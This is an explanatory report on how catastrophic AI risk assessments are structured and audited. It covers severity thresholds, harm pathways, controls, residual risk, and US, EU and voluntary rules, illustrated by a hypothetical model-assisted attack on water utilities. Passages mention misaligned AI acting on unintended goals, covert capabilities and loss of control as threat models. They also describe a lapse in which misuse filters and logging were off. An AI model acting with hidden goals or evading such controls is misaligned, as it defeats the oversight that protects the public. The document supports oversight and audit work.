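# Structuring Catastrophic AI Risk Assessments for Audit: Severity, Harm Pathways, Controls and Residual Risk

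## What does a catastrophic-risk assessment contain, and what does an audit of it check?

A catastrophic-risk assessment is a document in which an AI developer explains how its systems could contribute to mass death, very large economic damage, or the loss of human control over AI. The developer describes the harm, explains the AI's part in it, lists the measures meant to prevent it, and judges how much risk remains. In an audit, an independent auditor checks those claims and the practices behind them against stated criteria, using evidence the auditor has tested.

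What counts as "catastrophic" differs between laws and companies, and some laws set specific thresholds. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, uses the term in its plain meaning in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), where it covers harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

### Hazard, harm, control and risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from older safety fields. A harm is injury or damage, and a hazard is a thing or condition that can cause it, such as high voltage or a pathogen. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A pathogen is the same hazard in a sealed freezer as in a ventilation duct, but the risk is much higher in the duct.

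A control is a measure that changes the risk. Preventive controls are meant to stop a step on the way to harm, and detective controls are meant to notice misuse, harmful behaviour or a failed control in time for someone to act. Inherent risk is the risk before counting any controls, and residual risk is what remains after counting the controls shown to work. Much of the difficulty lies in showing that controls work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that risk-management standards require assessors to consider how well controls operate, including the chance that they fail. Yet many controls for advanced AI are recent, and some have no sustained record in real use. A developer that counts a control without evidence that it works will report a residual risk that is too low.

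In a hypothetical case, a small criminal group pays for access to an AI model hosted on its developer's servers and uses it to help attack the computer systems of regional water utilities. Residents, hospitals and businesses in the region lose safe water.

If the model does well when the developer tests it on simulated break-ins, that result is evidence about the hazard. It doesn't show whether criminals could get the model to help them, whether they would have managed without it, whether the utilities could switch to manual operation, or whether the developer would notice in time. Ziosi and colleagues write that capability tests measure what a model can do and alone "cannot express risk". A poor score is also inconclusive, since testers may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than a real user would have. Ziosi and colleagues also find that many companies' safety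 frameworks concentrate on what the model can do and tends to do, and look less systematically at the setting in which people use it and the tools it can access.

### The parts of an assessment entry

An assessment entry is the written record for one scenario. It has eight parts, and their order matters because the developer uses the earlier ones as inputs to the later ones.

The entry starts with severity, or how bad the outcome could be. For the water utilities, the developer has to decide whether the scenario involves days of inconvenience or widespread illness and death. If the developer sets severity too low, it may drop the scenario from the assessment, and then nobody examines the rest of the entry.

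The assessment next identifies the affected parties, the people and institutions that would bear the harm whether or not they use the AI system. Residents are the obvious group, while dialysis patients, hospitals and fire services are easier to forget. A developer that forgets them will understate the severity and also miss some of the harm pathways. For example, a water outage long enough to close a hospital hurts people even if the water is never contaminated.

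Capability contribution is how much the AI system raises the chance or scale of harm, compared with a stated baseline without it. The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. The model may seem to add little if the developer compares it with a team of professional intruders, but the difference may be large if the developer compares what the same criminals can do with and without it. A developer that misjudges the contribution will look for the AI's role at the wrong steps of the attack.

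Those steps make up the harm pathway, the sequence from a hazard or an attacker's intention to the harm. Here, the group gets access to the model, gets useful help from it, enters a utility's systems, and disrupts the supply for long enough to hurt people. Developers assign controls to the steps they have written down, so a step they leave out gets no control, and the assessment doesn't show the gap.

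Upstream dependencies are things outside the model that the system or its safeguards rely on, such as a supplier, a data source or a training tool. The developer in the water case might rely on an outside firm to check customers' identities. If the entry omits that firm, the identity check looks more reliable than it is, and two controls that depend on the firm look independent of each other.

The developer states which preventive controls should stop each step of a harm pathway and how reliably they do so. It also describes its detective controls, including who would notice a failure, how soon, and what they could still do about it. A developer that is overconfident about prevention tends to neglect detection, because it sees little reason to look for failures it doesn't expect.

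The assessment ends with residual risk, where the developer combines the earlier parts into a judgement of how much risk remains. Any errors in those parts carry over into this judgement. A reader cannot tell from the word "low" whether the developer examined a pathway and found it well guarded or never considered it.

A lapse at Anthropic shows how such an error affects the rest of an assessment. The company employs outside contractors to give feedback on its models' answers, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a period when those conversations ran without the filters. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, and that the setting responsible also switched off logging. Anthropic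 published its February 2026 risk assessment during this period and had not considered the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. Because it missed this upstream dependency, it overstated a preventive control, the filters, while logging, a detective control, was also off. The residual-risk rating therefore counted a protection that part of the traffic did not have. The rating was wrong even though Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use.

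### Anthropic's Risk Report as a working format

Anthropic calls its periodic assessments Risk Reports and must publish one every three to six months. Version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 8, 2026, lists what they must contain. Each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models and any internal models that the company judges could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic uses "threat model" to mean a specific way in which a model might pose a threat. The required contents correspond roughly to the parts of an assessment entry, as follows.

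| Required content of a Risk Report | Corresponding part of an assessment entry |
|---|---|
| Criteria for choosing threat models, and the threat models themselves | Severity, affected parties, harm pathway |
| Evidence on each model's capabilities and behaviour | Capability contribution |
| Mitigations in place, with discussion of how effective they are | Preventive and detective controls |
| Any other factors material to the analysis | Upstream dependencies, if the drafters think of them |
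| Remaining absolute risk for each threat model | Residual risk |
| Overall risk, and whether benefits justify it | A decision across all the entries |

The policy's list has no separate item for affected parties or upstream dependencies, so whether a report covers them depends on its drafters. Anthropic must also describe its plans for monitoring each risk and any noteworthy departure from the practices in its previous report. It has further duties if it thinks industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, the risk its own systems add given the AI systems that already exist. It must then compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its judgement, and describe both the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

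An auditor who confused the two meanings of "absolute" risk would test the wrong claim. In the current policy, the absolute risk from a threat model is the risk that remains after mitigations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first in the series, used the word for the risk that would exist across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

The February report covers four threat models, each in the same format: the threat, the relevant models, their capabilities and behaviour, the mitigations, the overall risk, and future plans. The ratings range from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical and biological weapons. On that basis, Anthropic concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) organises its section on misalignment (AI systems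 acting on goals their developers did not intend) around eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. This format is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It also lets an outside critic challenge one claim and show which conclusions depend on it.

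A risk rating can rise even when the company has not found that the danger has grown. In a later system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic said it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" instead of "very low" because incidents in its cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. An auditor of such a rating has to examine both the company's central estimate and how it handled uncertainty.

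A Risk Report would not necessarily cover the water-utility scenario. The policy requires threat models for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund noted that the company had removed its earlier references to cyber operations without giving a reason. Anthropic must document its criteria for choosing threat models, so an auditor could start by checking whether those criteria exclude an attack on water supplies.

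Williams and Freund welcomed the reports, and in March 2026 they knew of no other leading developer that gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. But they had reservations because the system still relies largely on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

### Evaluation, review, certification and audit

Outsiders can test a developer's account in several ways, and the names for them overlap. In AI work, an evaluation is a test of what a system can do or tends to do. But OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, defines "risk evaluation" as combining the result of a risk assessment with policy considerations to inform a decision. A model can therefore undergo dozens of AI evaluations without anyone having done a risk evaluation as OPSS defines it.

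A review is an expert's critique of an assessment, and its depth depends on what the expert is allowed to see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. The reviewers for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had much more information, including a private version of the report and extensive non-public data.

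Reviewers can also assess the argument for a conclusion separately from the conclusion itself. METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The rating might still have been correct, but a company that reaches a correct rating through a weak argument has little reason to expect its next rating to be correct.

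*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to give assurance that stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets applicable standards, or both. The auditor must judge against a standard other than personal opinion, and must test the developer's evidence instead of accepting it.

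Certification is a formal statement that a system or organisation meets a standard, and it may follow an audit. People who rely on a certificate usually never see the evidence behind it, so they need to know when the certificate is no longer true. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit certification should stay valid only while its assumptions hold, and that a material change should automatically downgrade it or trigger a review.

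Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside check. In the first, external reviewers comment on whether a Risk Report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it, and whether its redactions are reasonable. They give opinions and don't pass or fail the report. In the second, about once a year, a third party checks whether the company kept the policy's main procedural commitments. This check has a clear criterion but excludes substantive outcomes, so a company could pass it while misjudging the risk.

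### Turning a safety statement into an auditable claim

An auditor needs a claim that could turn out to be false, a criterion for judging it, and relevant evidence. Many safety statements include none of these. For example, a developer might claim, "Our safeguards robustly prevent criminals from using our models against critical infrastructure." If a criminal succeeded, the developer could reply that "robustly" never meant "always", or that the statement did not cover the route the criminal used.

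A usable version, also invented, would be longer and duller:

"Throughout the reporting period, every request to the hosted model, by any route, passed through the misuse filter. Before testing began, our safety policy set the minimum share of requests for help attacking water utilities that the filter had to block. In tests by people who did not build the filter, it blocked at least that share."

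The auditor can now judge the filter's performance against the share stated in a dated policy. The evidence is the list of access routes, the traffic records for each route, the test requests and the raw results, any of which could contradict the claim. The auditor can also ask whether the test requests resembled what a determined criminal group would send, since a filter that stops clumsy requests may miss careful ones.

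The new claim is much narrower than the old one because it concerns only one control in one entry. A developer that inferred low overall risk from it would commit what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, judging a whole system and organisation from one part. To audit a residual-risk rating of "low", the auditor needs claims of this kind for every part of the entry and must then check the reasoning that connects them. The developer must also have recorded in advance what would have led to a different rating.

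The word "every" is the hardest part of the claim to verify. An auditor can sample the records of each access route on the developer's list, but can't sample those of a route the list omits. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, which is the difficulty of confirming that the company has disclosed all the relevant systems, training runs and decision processes. Anthropic's bioweapon filter could have passed every test on the company's public products in all eleven months that it was off for the contractors.

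## Which laws, frameworks and promises set the rules?

An auditor can fail a developer only against a rule written in advance. For catastrophic risk, the rules come from three American states, a European code, a White House accord and the developers' own policies. Most require a developer to describe how it manages the risk, but very few set a limit on that risk. The rules on outside checks differ widely.

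| Source | Status in early December 2026 | What the developer does | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Law | Publishes and follows a risk framework; publishes summaries of its risk assessments | No duty to have one; the developer describes how it uses third parties |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Law, with effect from January 1, 2027 | Almost the same, "in detail" | As in California |
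| Illinois, SB 315 | Law, signed July 2026 | Much the same | Yes, an independent audit every year |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary route to showing compliance with a binding law | Gives the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria | Outside testing of models, with exceptions |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Sets up four layers of controls and audits | Yes, but with no date for finishing an audit |
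| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House of Representatives | Would write risk plans and report incidents | Would be compulsory |

### The state laws

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, review before release, cybersecurity, and the risks of using models inside the company.

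The list also includes the use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations, but the developer only has to describe its approach, which could be to commission no outside assessments. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it can lawfully report that none did.

SB 53 may not cover the water-utility scenario. Its definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold of harm and includes cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Criminals who direct the model step by step are overseeing it, so the developer could argue that the law does not require an assessment of their attack. The argument would be much weaker if the model ran most of the attack by itself.

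Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This is the law's closest equivalent to a requirement that risk ratings be accurate. A developer that published a rating of "low" without reasonable grounds might have broken this rule, but the state could act only if it found out. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, normally every three months, summaries of assessments of internal use. The law gives the office no express power to inspect a developer's records or order an audit. Developers must keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, which would help an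 auditor with access to them.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a company could satisfy the law while stating, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. It also correctly notes that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The company must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, so outsiders can see that it has weakened its policy, but the law does not prevent it from doing so.

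One argument for writing the law this way is the "evidence dilemma" described in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Singer, Bateman and colleagues. If policymakers act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later rules will need. The companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify their claims. Singer and colleagues think the early decisions about carrying out the law, including which companies it should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be, will shape how California manages these risks for years.

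For an auditor, the most important of these choices is how detailed the frameworks must be. If California accepts general descriptions, auditors will have little to verify. Singer and colleagues call the law a first step and say that the state must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". In the enacted text, the "trust" half of the design is much stronger than the "verify" half.

New York came close to a stricter law. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 for requiring companies to have reasonable safety protocols. The governor signed the act that December but negotiated an amendment, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the earlier text and replaced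 it with California's model. The third-party audit in earlier drafts is gone, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

New York's and California's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports differ slightly in wording, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. New York's amended bill, published by the State Senate, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A New York auditor could reasonably object to generalities that might pass in California. New York also allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and creates an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could ask for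 fuller risk assessments without a new statute. It is less clear whether it could order an audit, since its extra powers concern reporting and publication.

Illinois went further with SB 315, signed on July 6, which Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) identifies as the first state law to require third-party audits of large frontier developers. The audits must take place every year. The law applies to any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, which in practice means all the major ones. OpenAI endorsed it and, on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, published a governance framework designed to match the requirements of all three states.

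California has begun to regulate AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state if they check the controls a company needs to comply with California law, and it sets rules for their independence and the contents of their reports. SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of state-credentialed auditors called independent verification organisations. Developers still have some reason to pay for an audit, because one of the laws lets an audit count towards reducing their liability for harm.

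Newsom then asked a group of experts whether the state should go further. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight* (2026) reports that one proposal in the order was to have companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified under standards that an independent verification organisation considers adequate. The resulting recommendations, which appeared on November 18, would have the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are still only recommendations, but if legislators adopted them, an auditor in California would have a mandate and a criterion that the company had not written.

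### The European code

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. The Act covers more models than the American state laws because its threshold is 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of theirs.

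A California developer chooses the content of its framework and publishes it, whereas a signatory to the European Code has to meet criteria that it did not set alone and submit its framework to a regulator. The July 2025 version of the Code's Safety and Security chapter also calls for signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with exceptions, for instance when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Such testing provides useful evidence about what a model can do, but it is not an audit of the whole risk assessment. In the water-utility case, an evaluator could test the model thoroughly without checking whether the developer had considered hospitals.

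### The White House accord

In late September 2026, President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

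The accord has four layers, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment through internal controls. An internal team makes sure the controls work and someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

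The auditor's task under the third layer is narrow, because it is to check whether controls operate as the company itself intended. Suppose the developer in the water-utility case built a filter to stop only crude requests for help with an attack. The filter would be operating as intended when it let a careful request through. An auditor could confirm this and sign the report without having to say that the filter was inadequate.

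The signatories set no dates in September. They did so on December 3, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026) lists the dates in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
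| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could keep every dated promise without receiving an audit report. Companies are also to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so an auditor may have to agree the scope of the work before knowing what it will be judging. The standards will be internal, so the six companies could each adopt different ones. The White House's wording is weakest on the board review, which each company "will aim" to hold, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

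### A federal bill

Congress has a stronger proposal before it, a discussion draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require large developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months to check whether the developers are following their own safety plans. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the auditors would have full access to company records, staff and systems. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models.

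On July 23, the safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its aims as uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill for holding developers and their verifiers to one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". This standard is much more demanding than the June draft's check on compliance with a safety plan, because a developer could follow its plan exactly and still mitigate the risk badly. Under the bill, competing licensed verifiers would work out how to test for adequacy, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved unsound.

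Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan's office has said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. A federal audit requirement could therefore replace the Illinois one.

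### Why company frameworks make weak criteria

SB 53 and the RAISE Act hold developers to their own frameworks, so an auditor working under either law depends on what the companies wrote. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. For each score, they recorded a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. They took the criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management from aviation, nuclear power and banking to advanced AI.

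Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54%, so a company at the median could triple its score by adopting commitments that other companies had already made.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
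|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Even the best scores for analysis were low, which suggests that even the best-documented companies have not worked out how to do it. For governance, companies could improve by copying one another. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most scored close to zero on committing to look for risks that nobody has yet identified.

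For an auditor, the worst result concerns risk tolerance, the level of residual risk a decision-maker has declared acceptable in advance. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many of their thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

The method that Stelling and colleagues use as their benchmark shows why this matters. A developer first states the probability and severity of harm it will tolerate. It then sets how strong a control must be when a given sign of danger appears. In the water-utility case, if the model reaches a stated success rate in simulated attacks on industrial control systems, the misuse filter might have to block a stated share of attack requests. The developer also has to explain, using a model of how the attack would unfold, why blocking that share keeps the risk below its tolerance. If the filter can't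 block that share, the developer pauses development or deployment.

Without a tolerance, the last part of this reasoning has no target, so the auditor can measure how much the filter blocks but cannot say whether it blocks enough. The developer has still accepted some level of risk by choosing that filter, but nobody can see what the level is or notice if it later rises.

Vague wording causes a similar problem. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors, so if all of them lowered their standards together, each could still report that it was no worse than the rest.

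The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it documents. Scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Some frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since, so the ranking is out of date. But the complaint about undefined tolerances does not depend on the exact percentages, and anyone can check it by looking for a probability in a framework.

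### Auditing the procedure and auditing the conclusion

A procedural audit checks whether a company followed its own rules. In the water-utility case, the auditor would ask whether the developer ran the cyber tests named in its framework, ran them before release, and had the right person approve the result. A substantive audit checks whether the company's conclusion is right. The auditor would ask whether the tests resembled a real attack, whether the developer had missed a route to the water supply, and whether the evidence supports a "low" rating.

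A company can pass either audit and fail the other. For example, it might follow every step of a poor framework and badly underestimate the risk, or it might skip a required sign-off on a model that is safe. A reader who sees only the word "audited" cannot tell which of these happened.

Anthropic's yearly third-party compliance review is procedural. Penalties under SB 53 for breaching a framework also mainly concern procedure, as did the audit in the June federal draft. The accord's auditors will go beyond paperwork and test whether controls work, but they will test them against the company's own intentions. Of the American proposals, the FRONTIER Act's standard of adequate mitigation most directly requires a judgement on the risk itself.

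Procedural audits are popular partly because they are feasible. An auditor can use dated records to establish whether a test took place, but the science behind a substantive verdict is weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test settings. NPR also found evaluators working without a uniform set of rules. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California's expert group had to consider whether the state should define an adequate AI audit.

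An auditor can still assess a developer's argument about risk when the developer has set no limit on how much risk is acceptable. METR could criticize Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research without an agreed limit because it was criticizing the argument behind the rating. But an auditor would need a limit to conclude that the remaining risk to the water utilities' customers was acceptable, and would have to ask who had set it.

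## How severe must a harm be, and who would suffer it?

To fill in the first part of an assessment entry, a developer needs a threshold above which it treats a harm as catastrophic. Legislators, companies and researchers have chosen very different thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's voluntary policy on its models' most dangerous capabilities, uses the term "severe harm". For its survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) set a far higher threshold for deaths than OpenAI did.

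| Source | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident in which the model does one of three listed things |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same | Same, but a fall in the value of shares does not count | Same |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None on the number of incidents |
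| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No number | No number | Plain meaning, such as existential threats; no statutory definition adopted |
| Survey by Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Harm over five years; other kinds of harm also count |

The highest number of people in the table is 20,000 times the lowest. The money thresholds are closer together and in a different order, with OpenAI's the highest. Dividing each source's money threshold by its number of people gives a rough idea of their relative weight. The result is $20 million a person for SB 53, $100,000 for the survey, and about $100 million for OpenAI, if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion.

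These figures affect which disasters qualify, though nobody meant them as a price on a life. A disaster that killed 10,000 people and cost $5 billion would meet OpenAI's threshold but not the survey's. The survey's threshold would cover a financial collapse that cost $150 billion and killed nobody, which would arguably fall short of OpenAI's.

The state thresholds also changed as the legislation developed. An earlier version of SB 53, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, required harm to more than 100 people. The RAISE Act also used 100 when New York's governor first signed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

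A company may use one threshold for legal compliance and another in its voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, covers risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. It leaves out serious injuries, which count under SB 53, so an auditor checking legal compliance should work from the statute. OpenAI's voluntary threshold may also change, since the company said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic also covers statutory definitions in separate documents. Its own policy gives a comparison for one threat, novel chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic is concerned with events at least as bad as COVID-19.

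### One water attack under five definitions

Suppose the attack on the water utilities kills or seriously injures 70 people and causes $600 million in losses. These figures are invented for this comparison.

The casualties pass the threshold in California and New York, though the losses don't. But both states have the same condition on human oversight, so the attack might not count if the criminals directed the model step by step. The attack is nearly 30 times too small to count under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and a regional water failure is well short of the global destabilisation that Anthropic has in mind.

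MIT FutureTech, a research group, has published the survey's five-level scale in full. On that scale, up to 99 casualties is "substantial" harm, the middle level, and a loss of $600 million is "severe", the level above. The researchers told experts to use the highest level that applied, so the attack is severe, one level below catastrophic.

The result can also depend on how an assessor groups the losses. If the criminals attacked seven utilities over three months and caused ten casualties at each, the total would still be 70. But SB 53 covers only harm "arising from a single incident", and the definitions in AGORA's archived text don't specify what counts as one. The developer could argue that the attacks were seven separate incidents, each below the threshold, while the state could argue that the whole campaign was a single incident.

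After a pilot of the survey, Saeri and colleagues raised its financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. That reason makes sense only if many separate losses count together, so a wave of fraud that took $1 million from each of 100,000 victims would be catastrophic in the survey but might never be under SB 53.

SB 53 also excludes some harms whatever their size, including those from lawful federal government activity. A developer can avoid most of these disputes by recording its estimates of deaths, injuries and losses, and how it grouped them, before applying any label. Readers can then apply whichever definition they need.

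### Duration, reversibility and later effects

A death count leaves out much of what makes a disaster bad. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) collects other features from earlier work, including geographic scale, timeframe, recurrence and whether anyone can reverse the harm.

In the water case, an attack might kill very few people and still leave a whole region without water. The developer needs to estimate how long the outage would last as well as how many people it would reach, because most households can manage for a day on bottled water, but a hospital may have to close after a week. Engineers can restore corrupted software within days, but wrecked pumps take much longer to replace, and nobody can reverse a death. OpenAI gives reversibility particular weight by fully tracking a risk only if the harm would be immediate or impossible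 to remedy.

Chin also separates first-order effects from second-order ones, which assessors often neglect. If residents refused to drink tap water for months after the supply was safe again, that would be a second-order effect of the attack. An estimate that counted harm only until the supply was restored would miss it.

### Why severity comes before controls

A developer should estimate severity as if its own controls did not exist. Otherwise it might reason that its misuse filter would stop most of an attack, so the worst realistic outcome is a short outage. It might then drop the scenario, and nobody would test the filter. If it kept the scenario, it might count the filter again when estimating residual risk.

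The estimate without controls also shows the risk if a control turns out to be off, as Anthropic's bioweapon filters were for its contractors. In the first version of its framework, published in 2023, OpenAI planned to record risk levels before and after mitigation.

Protections outside the AI developer's control are harder to classify. The utilities might be able to shorten the outage by running their pumps by hand, but the developer may not be able to check this. The entry should at least state whether the severity estimate assumes manual operation.

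### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

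For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among the five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. They did this once assuming nobody took new measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table shows the average chance they gave to catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
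|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five remained above 10% and none fell below 5%.

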